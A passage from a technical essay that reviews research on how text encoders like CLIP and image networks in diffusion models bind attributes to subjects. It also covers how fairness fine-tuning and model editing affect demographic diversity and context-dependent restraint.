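Premise 2 is false for a famous name. The vector encodes the person's gender, ethnicity and approximate age, and the name also seems to strongly influence the picture. Struppek and colleagues point out that a celebrity's name can suppress the effect of a foreign letter elsewhere in the prompt. A generator that varies people by default would likewise need to let specific cues override its general tendency.

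If a name is obscure, CLIP may have learned no face for it and can use only what the name suggests. "Maria Rossi, a surgeon" suggests a woman, probably with some Italian ancestry, and leaves her other traits unspecified. A human reader who had never heard of her would know no more, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of the encoder. The exception is someone who is described in books but mentioned in few picture captions, such as a minor figure in the history of mathematics. An encoder trained only on text, like T5, might encode more about such a person than CLIP does.

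Roles and events can imply who should appear without naming anyone, and some probably work much like famous names. Before the edit, "President of the US" produced Trump, most likely because many pictures with that caption showed him. Pictures captioned "the pope" show a handful of elderly men, so CLIP could learn to associate the word with such men without learning the rule that popes must be male. "The Founding Fathers" is associated with a familiar set of paintings, and the word "Fathers" already indicates gender.

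This shortcut works only when the prompt uses the familiar phrase. "The delegates in Philadelphia in the summer of 1787" describes many of the same men, but a model would need to have learned that connection or be able to infer it. Of these experiments, only the president edits involve a role, and that office belongs to one heavily photographed person at any given time. Benchmarks that include roles, such as the pope, score the finished pictures, so they can't separate the encoder's contribution from the image network's.

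Recognising a name or role also doesn't determine which person it applies to. In "a nurse taking the pope's blood pressure", the generator should keep the pope as he is and remain free to vary the nurse. This requires information about which person is the pope and which is the nurse, as well as the fact that both are present.

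## How the image model reads the encoder's output

An image network can draw a pope and a nurse wrongly even when the text vectors encode which person is which. It might also draw them correctly when the vectors barely encode this. Researchers have tried to separate the encoder's contribution from the image network's by changing the vectors while keeping the image network fixed, or by pairing different image networks with the same encoder. Most of this work concerns coloured objects, so it applies only indirectly to people.

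### Which vectors make an apple blue

For a short prompt, most of the 77 vectors that Stable Diffusion receives are padding. *Magnet* compares the vectors at the words, the end marker and the padding that follows. In "blue apple", the vectors at "apple", the end marker and the padding can all draw on both words, but CLIP's left-to-right mask prevents the vector at "blue" from drawing on "apple".

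The researchers encoded 60 familiar objects with and without seven colours. The effect of a colour on the object's own vector varied a lot. For example, "black" and "white" changed the vector at "sheep" by very different amounts, and "blue apple" was an outlier among the coloured apples. The vector at the end marker varied less from colour to colour, probably because CLIP's loss trains it directly.

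To see which vectors the U-Net uses, the researchers combined vectors from two versions of a prompt, one with a colour word and one without. They always kept the vector at the colour word.

| Vector at "apple" taken from | End marker and padding taken from | Typical picture |
|---|---|---|
| "blue apple" | "blue apple" | blue, but often like a painting |
| "apple" | "blue apple" | similar, with a weaker colour in some examples |
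| "blue apple" | "apple" | realistic, but often not blue |
| "apple" | "apple" | realistic, but not blue |

The end marker and padding evidently have a large influence on colour. The last row is the strongest evidence, because the U-Net still received the vector at "blue". Even an ordinary combination like "green car" lost its colour in this condition. The U-Net received separate vectors for "green" and "car" but didn't combine them. These are example pictures without a count, so they don't show how often this happens.

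Another test divided the end marker and padding into three groups of about 25 vectors each. The image showed the colour well when the first group came from the prompt that mentioned it. Otherwise the colour was faint or missing, which suggests that the later padding loses some of the information about the colour.

This is fairly helpful for the prompt "a soldier in 1943", because the end marker and the 68 padding vectors after it can all contain information about the year.

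Prompts with two objects are harder. For a prompt with a bird and a car, the vectors at the two nouns affected separate parts of the picture, but the padding vectors affected both objects. According to *Magnet*, this mixing causes colours to spread between objects and objects to fuse. *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-Based Image Editing* gives a similar explanation for why an edit meant for one object also alters others.

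### Better vectors for the same U-Net

If the vectors cause the trouble, better vectors should help even when the U-Net stays the same. *Magnet* changes only the vectors at the objects. In "a red chair and a blue cup", the new vector at "cup" is

$$\hat{c}_{\text{cup}} = c_{\text{cup}} + \alpha\, v^{+} - \beta\, v^{-}.$$

Here $v^{+}$ is roughly the difference that "blue" makes to the vector at "cup", and $v^{-}$ is the difference that "red" makes. The method estimates both from five similar objects because estimates from a single object are unreliable. The strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are larger when the last padding vector for "blue cup" is less similar to the end marker.

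On 240 prompts with two coloured objects, people judged 74.0% of the colours correct, up from 59.1%. The objects were present in 68.6% of cases, up only slightly from 65.8%. The method still fails when an object is very strongly associated with one colour, as broccoli is with green.

Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, asked how far better vectors could go. They took prompts such as "a red book and a yellow table" and collected good pictures for each. Then they froze the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and adjusted the text vectors $c$ until they suited those pictures as well as possible:

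$$c^{*} = \arg\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right].$$

This is the loss used to train the generator, but here it changes the vectors and leaves the network fixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores from a model that answers questions about each object in the picture rose from 0.36 to 0.75 for colour, from 0.43 to 0.73 for texture and from 0.36 to 0.59 for shape. So the U-Net can draw these scenes much better than it usually does.

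The experiment doesn't establish that CLIP's original vectors lacked the pairing. Each prompt has 77 vectors of 768 numbers, and adjusting these 59,136 numbers could have added a lot of information from the pictures.

A second experiment is more informative on this point. Zarei and colleagues trained a single linear correction and applied it to every prompt. It replaces each vector $c_i$ with

$$c_i' = W^{\top}\left[c_{i-s};\dots;c_i;\dots;c_{i+s}\right] + b,$$

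where the brackets join the vector to its $s$ neighbours on each side. The correction sees only CLIP's output, so by the data-processing inequality it can't add information about the prompt. Even a version without neighbours raised the colour score of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.377 to 0.484. That version can't move information from "red" to "book", so it must have made something already present in each vector easier for the U-Net to use.

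The gains with neighbours were larger:

| Generator | Text encoder | Colour score, original | Colour score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP | 0.377 | 0.538 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | CLIP | 0.507 | 0.650 |
| SDXL | two CLIP-style encoders | 0.577 | 0.780 |
| PixArt-α | T5 | 0.388 | 0.529 |
| SD3 | two CLIP-style encoders and T5 | 0.816 | 0.821 |

The training pictures for the last three generators came from newer models, which helped: SDXL reached only 0.693 with the older pictures. Zarei and colleagues selected their training pictures with the automatic score they also used for evaluation, so the correction may be partly fitted to that score. When people compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, they preferred the corrected version in 52% of cases and the original in 35%, a real advantage but a smaller one than the automatic score indicated.

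PixArt-α is a diffusion transformer with a T5 encoder, and its original colour score was about as low as that of Stable Diffusion 1.4. This suggests that CLIP is not the only cause of low colour scores.

Zarei and colleagues found that CLIP's attention often favours the wrong colour word when a prompt describes two objects. In "a green bench and a red car", the vector at "car" should draw more on "red" than on "green". In CLIP's last layer, the second object's vector drew more on the wrong colour in 65.7% of such prompts, compared with 1.5% for the language model LLaMA 3, which also processes text from left to right. T5 also made fewer of these errors than CLIP. But when the researchers redirected CLIP's attention by hand, the colour score improved by only about 3%. They therefore attribute the problem mainly to the poor fit between CLIP's vectors and the U-Net, with misdirected attention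 as a minor cause.

### Taking the context out of the vectors

The experiments so far make the vectors better. Spingarn and colleagues made them worse, to see how much of the encoder's work the image network uses. For each word in a prompt, they proceeded as follows:

1. They collected many unrelated captions that contain the word at the same position.
2. They ran each caption through the text encoder and kept the vector or vectors at that word.
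3. They averaged these vectors, so that what the captions had in common remained and everything else largely cancelled out.
4. They put the averages in place of the original vectors and let the unchanged image network draw the picture.

After stripping, the vector at "cube" in "a red cube" encodes the word "cube" and its third position, but nothing about red. The researchers stripped the vectors from every encoder in a generator and also computed CLIP's pooled embedding from stripped vectors. Two simpler versions dropped the position, and one of those also treated the pieces of a split word separately.

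A vision-language model, Gemma 3, then compared pictures from the stripped and the full vectors without being told which was which. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which Gemma 3 judged the stripped version no worse. The figures in parentheses give the percentage in which it judged the full version no worse.

| Generator | DrawBench | GenEval | MS-COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|
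| SD3 | 62.8 (72.4) | 68.6 (73.5) | 70.5 (77.7) |
| FLUX.1 | 55.9 (79.0) | 73.6 (81.6) | 64.9 (82.2) |
| FLUX.2 | 54.0 (85.2) | 66.9 (96.9) | 66.5 (91.1) |

On GenEval and MS-COCO, the stripped vectors did about as well as the full vectors or better in at least roughly 65% of comparisons. That share was lower for all three generators on DrawBench, which has harder prompts. People who compared pictures for 30 DrawBench prompts saw no significant difference in 63% of cases, preferred the full vectors in 20% and the stripped ones in 16%.

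"No worse" is a generous standard, because the judge's instructions also counted two poor pictures as a tie. GenEval's own scoring checks whether each picture is correct:

| GenEval score (%) | Two objects, full | Two objects, stripped | Attribute binding, full | Attribute binding, stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 | 82.6 | 77.5 | 52.0 | 49.8 |
| FLUX.1 | 90.4 | 88.8 | 54.8 | 55.1 |
| FLUX.2 | 92.7 | 58.9 | 66.8 | 49.5 |

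SD3 and FLUX.1 matched attributes to objects almost as well with stripped vectors, so they must have derived the pairings from the words and their order. Attention maps from FLUX.1 fit this account. With stripped vectors for a prompt about a green backpack and a yellow suitcase, the attention for "green" was diffuse at first and became concentrated on the backpack as the picture formed.

Without context, FLUX.2 lost its advantage in binding and often failed to show two objects correctly. Its image network apparently learned to rely on the context that the language-model encoder provides. The finding that image networks need little more than words and positions therefore holds much better for SD3 and FLUX.1 than for FLUX.2.

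Some prompts need context in all three generators. When the picture had to include written text, the stripped vectors did as well or better in only 24–37% of cases, because quotation marks around a word change its vector and averaging removes that change. On a benchmark of long, detailed prompts, they did so in 47.2% of cases for SD3, 57.0% for FLUX.1 and 41.5% for FLUX.2. Without position information, these figures fell below 20%.

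The method may also handle names poorly. It keeps the pieces of a single word together, so "1943" stays whole, but it treats "Van" and "Gogh" as separate words. Spingarn and colleagues suggest that keeping multi-word idioms together could improve the results. The same might be true of full names, though they don't report testing this.

### U-Nets depend more on the encoder

The older generators failed when given stripped vectors. On DrawBench, images from stripped vectors were at least as good as those from unstripped vectors in only 0.2% of comparisons for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 4% for SDXL. The stripped-vector images were unrelated to the prompts and looked similar to one another.

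This collapse is too complete to be only a failure of binding. A network that recognised the words but mixed up which ones belong together should still draw a recognisable dog when the prompt mentions one. The padding may be partly responsible. Spingarn and colleagues filled the unused positions with vectors from an empty prompt, and *Magnet*'s swaps indicate that the U-Net gets much of its information from those positions. A U-Net that receives mostly these vectors may well draw something unrelated to the prompt.

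The old and new generators also differ in their encoders, size and training data. To isolate the effect of the image network, Spingarn and colleagues trained a small U-Net and a small diffusion transformer from scratch. Both had about 30 million parameters and used the same frozen T5 encoder. They were trained on 10,000 tiny pictures with captions such as "a red circle left of a blue square". Three shapes in four colours give 12 possible objects. Each caption combines two objects with one of two relations, so there are 12 × 12 × 2 = 288 possible captions.

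The transformer's pictures were no worse with stripped vectors than with full ones in 67.56% of comparisons, compared with 26.27% for the U-Net. Both models used the same encoder, so the difference can't come from the encoder.

A plausible explanation is that the text vectors stay fixed in a U-Net but keep changing in the transformers of SD3 and FLUX.1. If the encoder's vector at "circle" contains nothing about red, a U-Net has to connect the two words through the image, while a transformer can add the missing information to the vector as it passes through the layers.

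The test measures how much each network depends on context, not how well it binds when it has full vectors, so a U-Net with a good encoder may still bind well. But the result implies that an encoder's poor binding does more damage in a U-Net, which has fewer ways to compensate.

### Rewriting the prompt and steering attention

Another way to test this division of labour is to reword a prompt so that the pairings are easier to read. *CCG Diffusion* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) starts by parsing the prompt grammatically. If the prompt describes two objects, the method adds a short layout to the front of it, placing one object on the left and the other on the right. It also adjusts the developing picture so that each object's words attend to the assigned half.

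The complete method raised the colour score from 0.379 to 0.742 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and from 0.680 to 0.807 on Sana, a diffusion transformer whose encoder is the language model Gemma 2. Removing the added text lowered the score by 0.065 for Sana and 0.021 for Stable Diffusion. Removing the adjustment that assigns each object to a half lowered the score by 0.030 for Stable Diffusion but caused no significant loss for Sana.

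The contrast was larger for ambiguous sentences such as "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope". Yamaki and colleagues rephrase this as "It is the girl with a telescope that the boy looks at" to make clear that the girl has the telescope. Without such rephrasing, the share of pictures with the intended meaning fell by 18.0 percentage points for Sana and by a statistically insignificant 4.1 points for Stable Diffusion.

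Yamaki and colleagues suggest that Gemma represents word order and grammar well and CLIP represents them poorly. This is reasonable, but Sana also has a different image network, a transformer instead of a U-Net. If the transformer can use word order itself, it would benefit from clearer word order even with a mediocre encoder. Separating the two explanations would require connecting Gemma to a U-Net or CLIP to a transformer. The pattern also isn't uniform, since the added text helped the two generators almost equally for texture.

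Stable Diffusion scored 0.742 with the same CLIP encoder and the same U-Net, nearly double its original score and higher than that of unmodified Sana. CLIP's poor binding seriously handicaps this generator, but it evidently doesn't put a fixed limit on the score.

### A medieval king beside a modern tourist

Suppose a user asks for "a medieval king beside a modern tourist", and the developers want to vary the tourist's gender and ethnicity but not the king's. The generator has to link "medieval" to the king and "modern" to the tourist, then vary only the tourist.

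In Stable Diffusion 1.5, CLIP's mask stops each vector from drawing on later words. The vector at "king" can draw on "medieval" but not on "modern" or "tourist", while the vector at "tourist" can draw on everything before it, including "medieval king". In the word vectors, the king's era can therefore leak into the tourist, but not the other way round. If eras follow the same pattern as colours, the vector at "tourist" will often draw more on "medieval" than on "modern" in the last layer. The vectors at the end marker and padding draw on both descriptions, so leakage in either direction remains possible there.

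Word order matters here too, as in the soldier example. In "a king from the Middle Ages beside a tourist from today", the king's era comes after the word "king", so the U-Net would have to find it in later vectors. *Magnet*'s examples suggest that the U-Net does this badly when two objects share the padding vectors.

"King" already suggests a man, a crown and the past, while "tourist" suggests the present, so a generator could get this picture mostly right without binding the adjectives to the nouns. "A medieval merchant beside a modern merchant" would be a much harder test, because only the adjectives distinguish the two people.

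SD3 and FLUX.1 need less from their encoders than FLUX.2 seems to. If they handle eras the way they handle colours, the prompt only has to place "medieval" just before "king" and "modern" just before "tourist", because the image network can connect adjacent words itself. FLUX.2 seems to need its encoder to indicate how the words relate, but that encoder is a large language model, which should be good at this.

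A simple calculation shows what leakage would do to diversity. Suppose that half of all tourists and none of the kings should be women, and that each person takes a share $\lambda$ of their demographic distribution from the other. The generator then draws women with probabilities

$$p_{\text{tourist}} = 0.5\,(1-\lambda), \qquad p_{\text{king}} = 0.5\,\lambda.$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, 40% of the tourists and 10% of the kings are women, so the tourists vary too little and the kings too much. The claim about CLIP predicts that the two people have the same distribution, which happens only at $\lambda = 0.5$. Real leakage is unlikely to be this simple, and in CLIP it may run mostly in one direction, but partial leakage should distort the proportions without making diversity unconditional.

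### Leakage between similar figures

The tourist might also end up with the king's beard, which the prompt never mentions. *DeLeaker* (Ventura, Toker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of error, semantic leakage, from attribute binding errors, which misplace something the prompt states, such as a colour. In semantic leakage, features that come with one object transfer to another, as when a horse gets a cow's ears. This is more likely between objects that look alike, such as a horse and a donkey, than between a cow and a parrot.

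Two people are very similar subjects, so they should be especially prone to it. Gender and ethnicity are also features of this kind, since prompts usually imply them rather than state them. A generator could therefore put "medieval" and "modern" in the right places and still give the two people similar faces.

A stronger encoder doesn't eliminate leakage. Ventura and colleagues collected 1,130 pictures with visible leakage, all from FLUX.1, which uses T5 vectors. Their remedy uses the attention maps to find each subject's region, then weakens attention between the subjects and strengthens attention between each subject's words and its region. For pairs of animals, an automatic judge rated the new picture better in 56% of cases and worse in 19%.

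Strengthening the link between each subject and its own words helped most. Without this step, the number of major improvements fell by 46%. Weakening the connections among the text tokens made the results slightly worse. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the alignment between text and image rather than the text vectors. That conclusion goes a little far, because correcting the alignment could improve the results even if the error started in the text vectors.

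*Follow the Flow* (2025) found that some leakage begins in the text encoder, including in FLUX.1. Its remedy is to encode each item separately with its own description, such as "standing zebra", and insert the resulting vectors into the full prompt. With this fix, 20% of the test prompts still showed leakage in one version of FLUX.1 and 14% in another. For the king and the tourist, this would mean encoding "a medieval king" and "a modern tourist" separately, so that neither could affect the other's vectors. The image network could still mix them later.

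### From colours and animals to people

The claim about CLIP is strongest for a U-Net that gets all its text input from CLIP-style encoders and has to draw several people with different cues. The encoder mixes the cues, and the U-Net has little ability to sort them out. Poor binding in CLIP is a much weaker reason to expect the same diversity everywhere when the image has only one person, or when the model is a diffusion transformer that uses another encoder besides CLIP.

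However, this conclusion extrapolates from fruit, furniture, animals and geometric shapes. *Magnet*, Zarei and colleagues, Spingarn and colleagues, Yamaki and colleagues, and Ventura and colleagues did not measure the gender or ethnicity of the people in their pictures. Skin tone might behave like the colour of a vase, or it might depend on the whole figure.

*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) does deal with demographics, in pictures of two to four people. Without intervention, the groups were stereotyped and homogeneous at every size. The method locates each person with a mask and steers that region towards a chosen gender and race. For example, one pair of nurses became a Black man and an Asian woman, and the masks kept the change from affecting their uniforms or the background.

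All the people in such a picture have the same occupation, so the method doesn't have to match cues to people. But it shows that a generator can vary people separately even when the prompt doesn't distinguish them. For the king and the tourist, a system could steer only the tourist's region if it could identify that region. The attention maps could help with this, since Ventura and colleagues found that they locate each subject accurately from the first denoising step. In their cases of leakage, though, the regions began to blend by the middle of denoising.

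A direct test would use pairs of prompts such as "a medieval king beside a modern tourist" and "a modern king beside a medieval tourist", and record each person's gender and ethnicity separately. Running the test on a U-Net and a transformer with the same encoder would show how much of any leakage between the two descriptions comes from the image network.

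## Training a generator to diversify, and which examples teach an exception

If its training rewarded variety for every prompt, a generator could link "medieval" to the king and "modern" to the tourist and still vary both people. This is the main alternative to the claim that CLIP loses the cue. The encoder may represent the cue, but no training example showed the generator when to limit variety. Adding such examples should fix the problem if only they were missing, but can't help if CLIP has lost the cue.

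### A rule with two features

Let $p$ be the probability that a simple logistic rule decides to vary the people in a picture:

$$p = \sigma(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

The feature $x_1$ is 1 if the prompt asks for a person, and $x_2$ is 1 if it names a historical setting. Each training prompt has a label $y$, which is 1 for "vary" and 0 for "hold back". With the usual log loss, the gradient for the second weight is

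$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,x_{2,i}.$$

Suppose the training prompts are all like "a doctor" (label 1) or "a bowl of fruit" (label 0). None names a historical setting, so every term in the sum is zero and $w_2$ stays at its initial value of 0. If training stops at $b = -3$ and $w_1 = 6$, the rule diversifies "a doctor" with probability $\sigma(3) \approx 0.95$ and "a bowl of fruit" with probability 0.05. The probability for "a soldier in 1943" is also 0.95, because the input includes the historical setting but $w_2 = 0$ gives it no effect.

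Adding "a soldier in 1943" with label 0 gives $w_2$ a gradient of 0.95, so one step at a learning rate of 1 lowers the weight to −0.95. If the other weights stay fixed, four steps bring it to about −3.2 and the probability to 0.45, and at −6 the probability is 0.05. In practice, the new example also pushes $b$ and $w_1$ down, because the prompt also describes a person. The ordinary examples have to stay in the training data to push them back up.

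The contrast examples also need to be paired with examples that have the same subject but the opposite label, such as "a soldier today" with label 1. Otherwise the rule can fit the training data by attaching the exception to "soldier" alone.

### When features overlap

CLIP's vectors don't reserve one number for each cue. Suppose instead that each setting has its own direction, a vector of length one, and that these directions are at right angles to whatever encodes "person". If the contrast examples all come from one setting $v$ and training gives that direction a weight of −6, the score for a person in some other setting $v'$ is

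$$3 - 6\,v\cdot v'.$$

The similarities in this table are invented, to show how the exception spreads after training on 1943 alone.

| Setting in the prompt | Similarity to 1943 | Probability of diversifying |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 1916 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| a 1940s-themed party today | 0.8 | 0.14 |
| the 18th century | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| a nationality | 0.2 | 0.86 |

Because the features for different years overlap, the rule can handle years missing from its training examples, which it could not do if each year had a separate feature. The overlap also keeps the rule from diversifying the guests at the themed party, who could be anyone, until someone adds that prompt with label 1. CLIP's year vectors are in near-chronological order, which suggests that exceptions would carry over well between neighbouring years. Nationalities and names probably need their own examples.

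Overlap also means that a cue's weight moves away from zero even without contrast examples. If "1943" partly shares a direction with "person", ordinary training on people also changes the score for "1943", which may help or hurt. In addition, a pretrained generator already draws women for "woman", and diversity training may leave that unchanged.

### Fine-tuning on a thousand occupations

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to match a chosen distribution of gender and race. Their distributional alignment loss works on a batch of pictures from one prompt:

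1. A classifier estimates the probability of each class, such as male or female, for the face in each picture.
2. The method draws a random set of labels from the target distribution and assigns them to the pictures so that the total change is as small as possible.
3. Averaging over many such draws gives each picture $i$ a most likely target class $y_i$ and a confidence $c_i$ in that target.
4. Training pushes each picture towards its target and skips those with a confidence below a threshold $C$:

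$$L_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,c_i \ge C}\log h_{y_i}(x_i).$$

Here $N$ is the number of pictures in the batch, and $h_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the classifier's probability for the target class of picture $i$. If 20 of 24 pictures show men and the target is an even split, the loss tends to push the least clearly male faces towards female. Other terms keep the faces realistic and each picture close to the one the original model generates from the same noise.

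The training prompts all used a single template, "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person", filled in with 1,000 occupations, and the target for every prompt was the same even distribution. This is the same situation as the two-feature rule without a contrast example.

Shen and colleagues also compared tuning different parts of the model. They measured gender bias on 50 new occupations as the gap between the shares of men and women, so 0 is an even split and 1 is a single gender.

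| Part tuned | Gender bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| Five learned vectors placed before every prompt | 0.24 |
| Text encoder | 0.23 |
| U-Net | 0.22 |
| Text encoder and U-Net | 0.17 |

The U-Net learned to diversify from CLIP's original vectors about as well as a retuned encoder did. Some of its gain is spurious, because the tuned U-Net produced more faces that the classifier assigned to one gender and people would assign to the other. It also damaged skin texture. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the text encoder or the prompt vectors, and their main results come from a tuned encoder. That choice suits their purpose but doesn't help in judging CLIP, since the tuning itself might weaken a cue that the original encoder carried. The five prompt vectors are the closest thing to a general instruction to vary people. They are identical for every prompt, so any exception has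 to come from how the rest of the model combines them with the user's words.

The training also reduced bias on prompts very different from the template. For "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." gender bias fell from 0.80 to 0.23. For "English writer and essayist" gender bias fell from 0.86 to 0.37, and racial bias fell from 0.50 to 0.38. With four racial groups, a score of 0.50 means that everyone depicted belonged to the same group. The evaluation again treats zero as ideal, although an even four-way split would not match English writers of any period.

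The only check for restraint is informal. Shen and colleagues took 19 prompts by real users and compared six pictures from each model. "Woman" still produced women, and the actress Elizabeth Olsen and the rapper Juice WRLD remained recognisable, but Snoop Dogg seemed to come out worse. These are the lead author's impressions of a small sample, and the study did not measure whether an era or a nationality in the prompt limits who appears.

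The loss could use a different target for each prompt. In one experiment, the researchers set a target of 25% older people instead of an even split and got 24.8% on average. They could have given "a Wehrmacht soldier" its own target, or dropped the alignment loss for that prompt and kept only the terms that preserve the original image.

### Reinforcement learning on neutral prompts

A newer method rewards sets of pictures instead of single ones. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, score a set of $k$ pictures by taking the best example of each category and adding up those scores. If every picture belongs to exactly one category and category $d$ has probability $q_d$, the expected score is

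$$\sum_d w_d\left[1-(1-q_d)^k\right].$$

The bracket is the chance that at least one of the $k$ pictures falls in category $d$. With $k=5$, one extra percentage point of probability adds about 4.6 points to that chance for a category at 2%, but only about 0.13 points for a category at 60%. Training therefore favours rare categories, and with equal weights $w_d$ the only optimum is an even distribution.

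Onoda and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1 on 1,080 variations of "a photo of the face of a person", with equal weights throughout. They tuned only the image network. On 200 occupations outside the training set, the share of Stable Diffusion's faces that the classifier FairFace labelled White fell from 57% to 27%. When they instead used a reward adapted from *HoloFair* (2026), based on counting the pictures in each category, the share fell only to 48%.

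To look for side effects, Onoda and colleagues generated eight pictures for each of 80 prompts about things like landscapes, food and empty rooms. People appeared in about 10 of the 640 pictures (1.6%), compared with about 14 (2.2%) before training. So the model hadn't learned to put people everywhere, even though every training prompt was for a picture of a person. But this only tests whether the model distinguishes prompts for pictures of people from other prompts. They report no test with historical settings or named people, and they acknowledge that aiming for an even mix of groups is wrong when a prompt's context implies a particular group.

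Their results on gender in FLUX.1 are more informative about the missing examples. For a sample of the neutral training prompts, the original model drew 91% women, so training rewarded it for drawing more men. For the occupation prompts, it already drew 65% men, so a generator that had learned to balance the genders would have drawn more women there. After training, the share of men was still 65%, or 71% with the counting reward. Training had apparently pushed the model towards drawing men, whatever the prompt.

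Onoda and colleagues then trained on 1,000 occupation prompts, using occupations that didn't appear in the test. The balance score for gender, which is 1 for an even split, rose from 0.705 to 0.795. The encoders, one of which was T5, hadn't changed, so the change in behaviour came from the choice of examples. But none of those examples were cases where the model should not diversify, so the result supports only half of the rival explanation. It shows that poorly chosen prompts can produce a crude rule in a generator with a good encoder, but not whether contrast examples would refine that rule.

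### Edits that should leave other prompts alone

Model-editing methods come closer to testing restraint, because an edit is supposed to change the images for some prompts and not others. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced TIME, which edits the matrices that turn CLIP's vectors into keys and values in Stable Diffusion 1.4. These matrices hold 2.2% of the image model's parameters, and TIME leaves the text encoder unchanged. To make roses blue by default, TIME adjusts the matrices so that "a pack of roses" yields nearly the same keys and values as "a pack of blue roses", with a penalty on changes to the original matrices.

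Each of the 104 test edits came with five related prompts whose images should change and five neighbouring prompts whose images should not. For example, an edit that makes dogs green should also make puppies green but leave cats unchanged. CLIP classified each image by which description it matched.

| Pictures with the desired result (%) | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited prompt | 10.5 | 88.1 |
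| Related prompts that should change | 12.3 | 69.0 |
| Neighbouring prompts that should not change | 90.1 | 68.3 |

Restraint got much worse when Orgad and colleagues made 82 edits at once, and only 47% of the pictures for neighbouring prompts were still correct. A stronger penalty improves restraint but weakens the edit. On a small validation set, a very strong penalty raised the score for neighbouring prompts from 65% to 75% but cut the score for related prompts from 68% to 33%. Tuning the text encoder instead gave lower scores on both than the edit with the weaker penalty, at 47% and 58% in the best-balanced version.

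TIME can also reduce gender imbalance in images of professions. Averaged over 35 professions, the imbalance fell from 0.57 to 0.28 when Orgad and colleagues edited one profession at a time, but only to 0.48 when they edited all of them together. The edits interfered with each other. For example, an edit that increased the share of women among software developers also increased it among CEOs.

Explicit cues in the prompt mostly kept their effect after the edits. After edits that pushed professions towards men, prompts for "a female" member of the profession still produced women 99.7% of the time. After an edit to "physician", "a pregnant doctor" produced only women. TIME had no contrast examples for either case, so a generator doesn't always need them. The original model's response to "female" and "pregnant" was presumably strong enough to outweigh the edit. A year has less influence on who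 appears, judging by the pictures of cooking and education in past centuries, so its effect is probably easier to override.

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, added something very like contrast examples. Their method changes the same matrices but takes two lists, $E$ of phrases to edit and $P$ of phrases to preserve:

$$\min_W \sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j - W_{\text{old}}\,c_j\rVert^2.$$

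The first sum moves each edited phrase to a new output $v_i^*$, and the second penalises any change to the outputs of preserved phrases. To diversify professions, the method edits them in small steps, checks the gender ratio in sample pictures, and moves each profession to the preserve list once it is within five percentage points of the target. The average imbalance fell from 0.67 to 0.22. TIME reached 0.44 in the same comparison, and 0.31 with a preserve list added, so preserving phrases evidently reduces interference. But the list protected professions that the method had already balanced, and it included no prompts where the subject's gender is a matter of historical fact.

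Gandikota and colleagues measured the effect on prompts that should not change, but in a different task. They made the model forget one of ten kinds of object, such as churches or golf balls, and used a classifier to check pictures of the other nine. Accuracy on those nine was 78.2% before the edit and 79.8% after it, without any preserve list. A church and a golf ball have little in common, whereas TIME's tests used close neighbours like dogs and cats. The two results differ as one would expect if damage depends on how much the vectors overlap.

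CLIP's left-to-right mask also limits both methods, because it makes the vector at "doctor" the same in "a doctor" and "a doctor in 1850". The edited matrix acts on each vector separately, so it must give "doctor" the same key and value in both prompts, whatever the preserve list contains. An exception would have to come from the vectors at the year, the end marker and the padding. In "a female doctor" and "a pregnant doctor", the cue comes before the noun and changes its vector, which may partly explain why the edits preserved these prompts so well. Fine-tuning the whole U-Net avoids this restriction because its layers can combine "doctor" with the year.

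Some methods for adding diversity remove information from the text encoding. *FairImagen* (2025) projects CLIP-based prompt embeddings into a subspace that minimizes group-specific information. When Onoda and colleagues tuned this method for its highest fairness score, the similarity between prompts and images fell from 0.222 to 0.152. If a generator tuned this way ignored a nationality in the prompt, the projection would be a more likely cause than CLIP.

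### An experiment to separate the explanations

Stable Diffusion 1.5 would suit a direct test, because everything it knows about a prompt comes from CLIP. The experiment could run as follows.

1. Freeze the text encoder and make two copies of the U-Net.
2. Train one copy only on open prompts, such as occupations, with an even target.
3. Train the other on the same prompts plus contrast examples that name eras, nationalities and people. For these, the target is whatever the original model drew.
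4. Test both copies on eras, nationalities and names that neither saw in training, and score variety on open prompts separately from restraint on the others.

Using the original model's pictures as targets for the contrast examples keeps the experiment focused on whether the model detects the cue. With historically accurate targets, a failure could mean either that the model missed the cue or that it lacks information about who served in which army. The open prompts should include counterparts to the contrast prompts, such as "a soldier today", and the year should come before the noun in some prompts and after it in others. The test names should belong to people famous enough that CLIP associates their names with their faces.

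| Behaviour of the copy trained with contrast examples | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Holds back for unseen cues | CLIP supplied enough, and only the examples were missing |
| Holds back only for cues from training | The examples were too few, or CLIP gives similar cues too little in common |
| Diversifies even the training cues | The cue is too faint in CLIP's vectors, or the U-Net can't use it |

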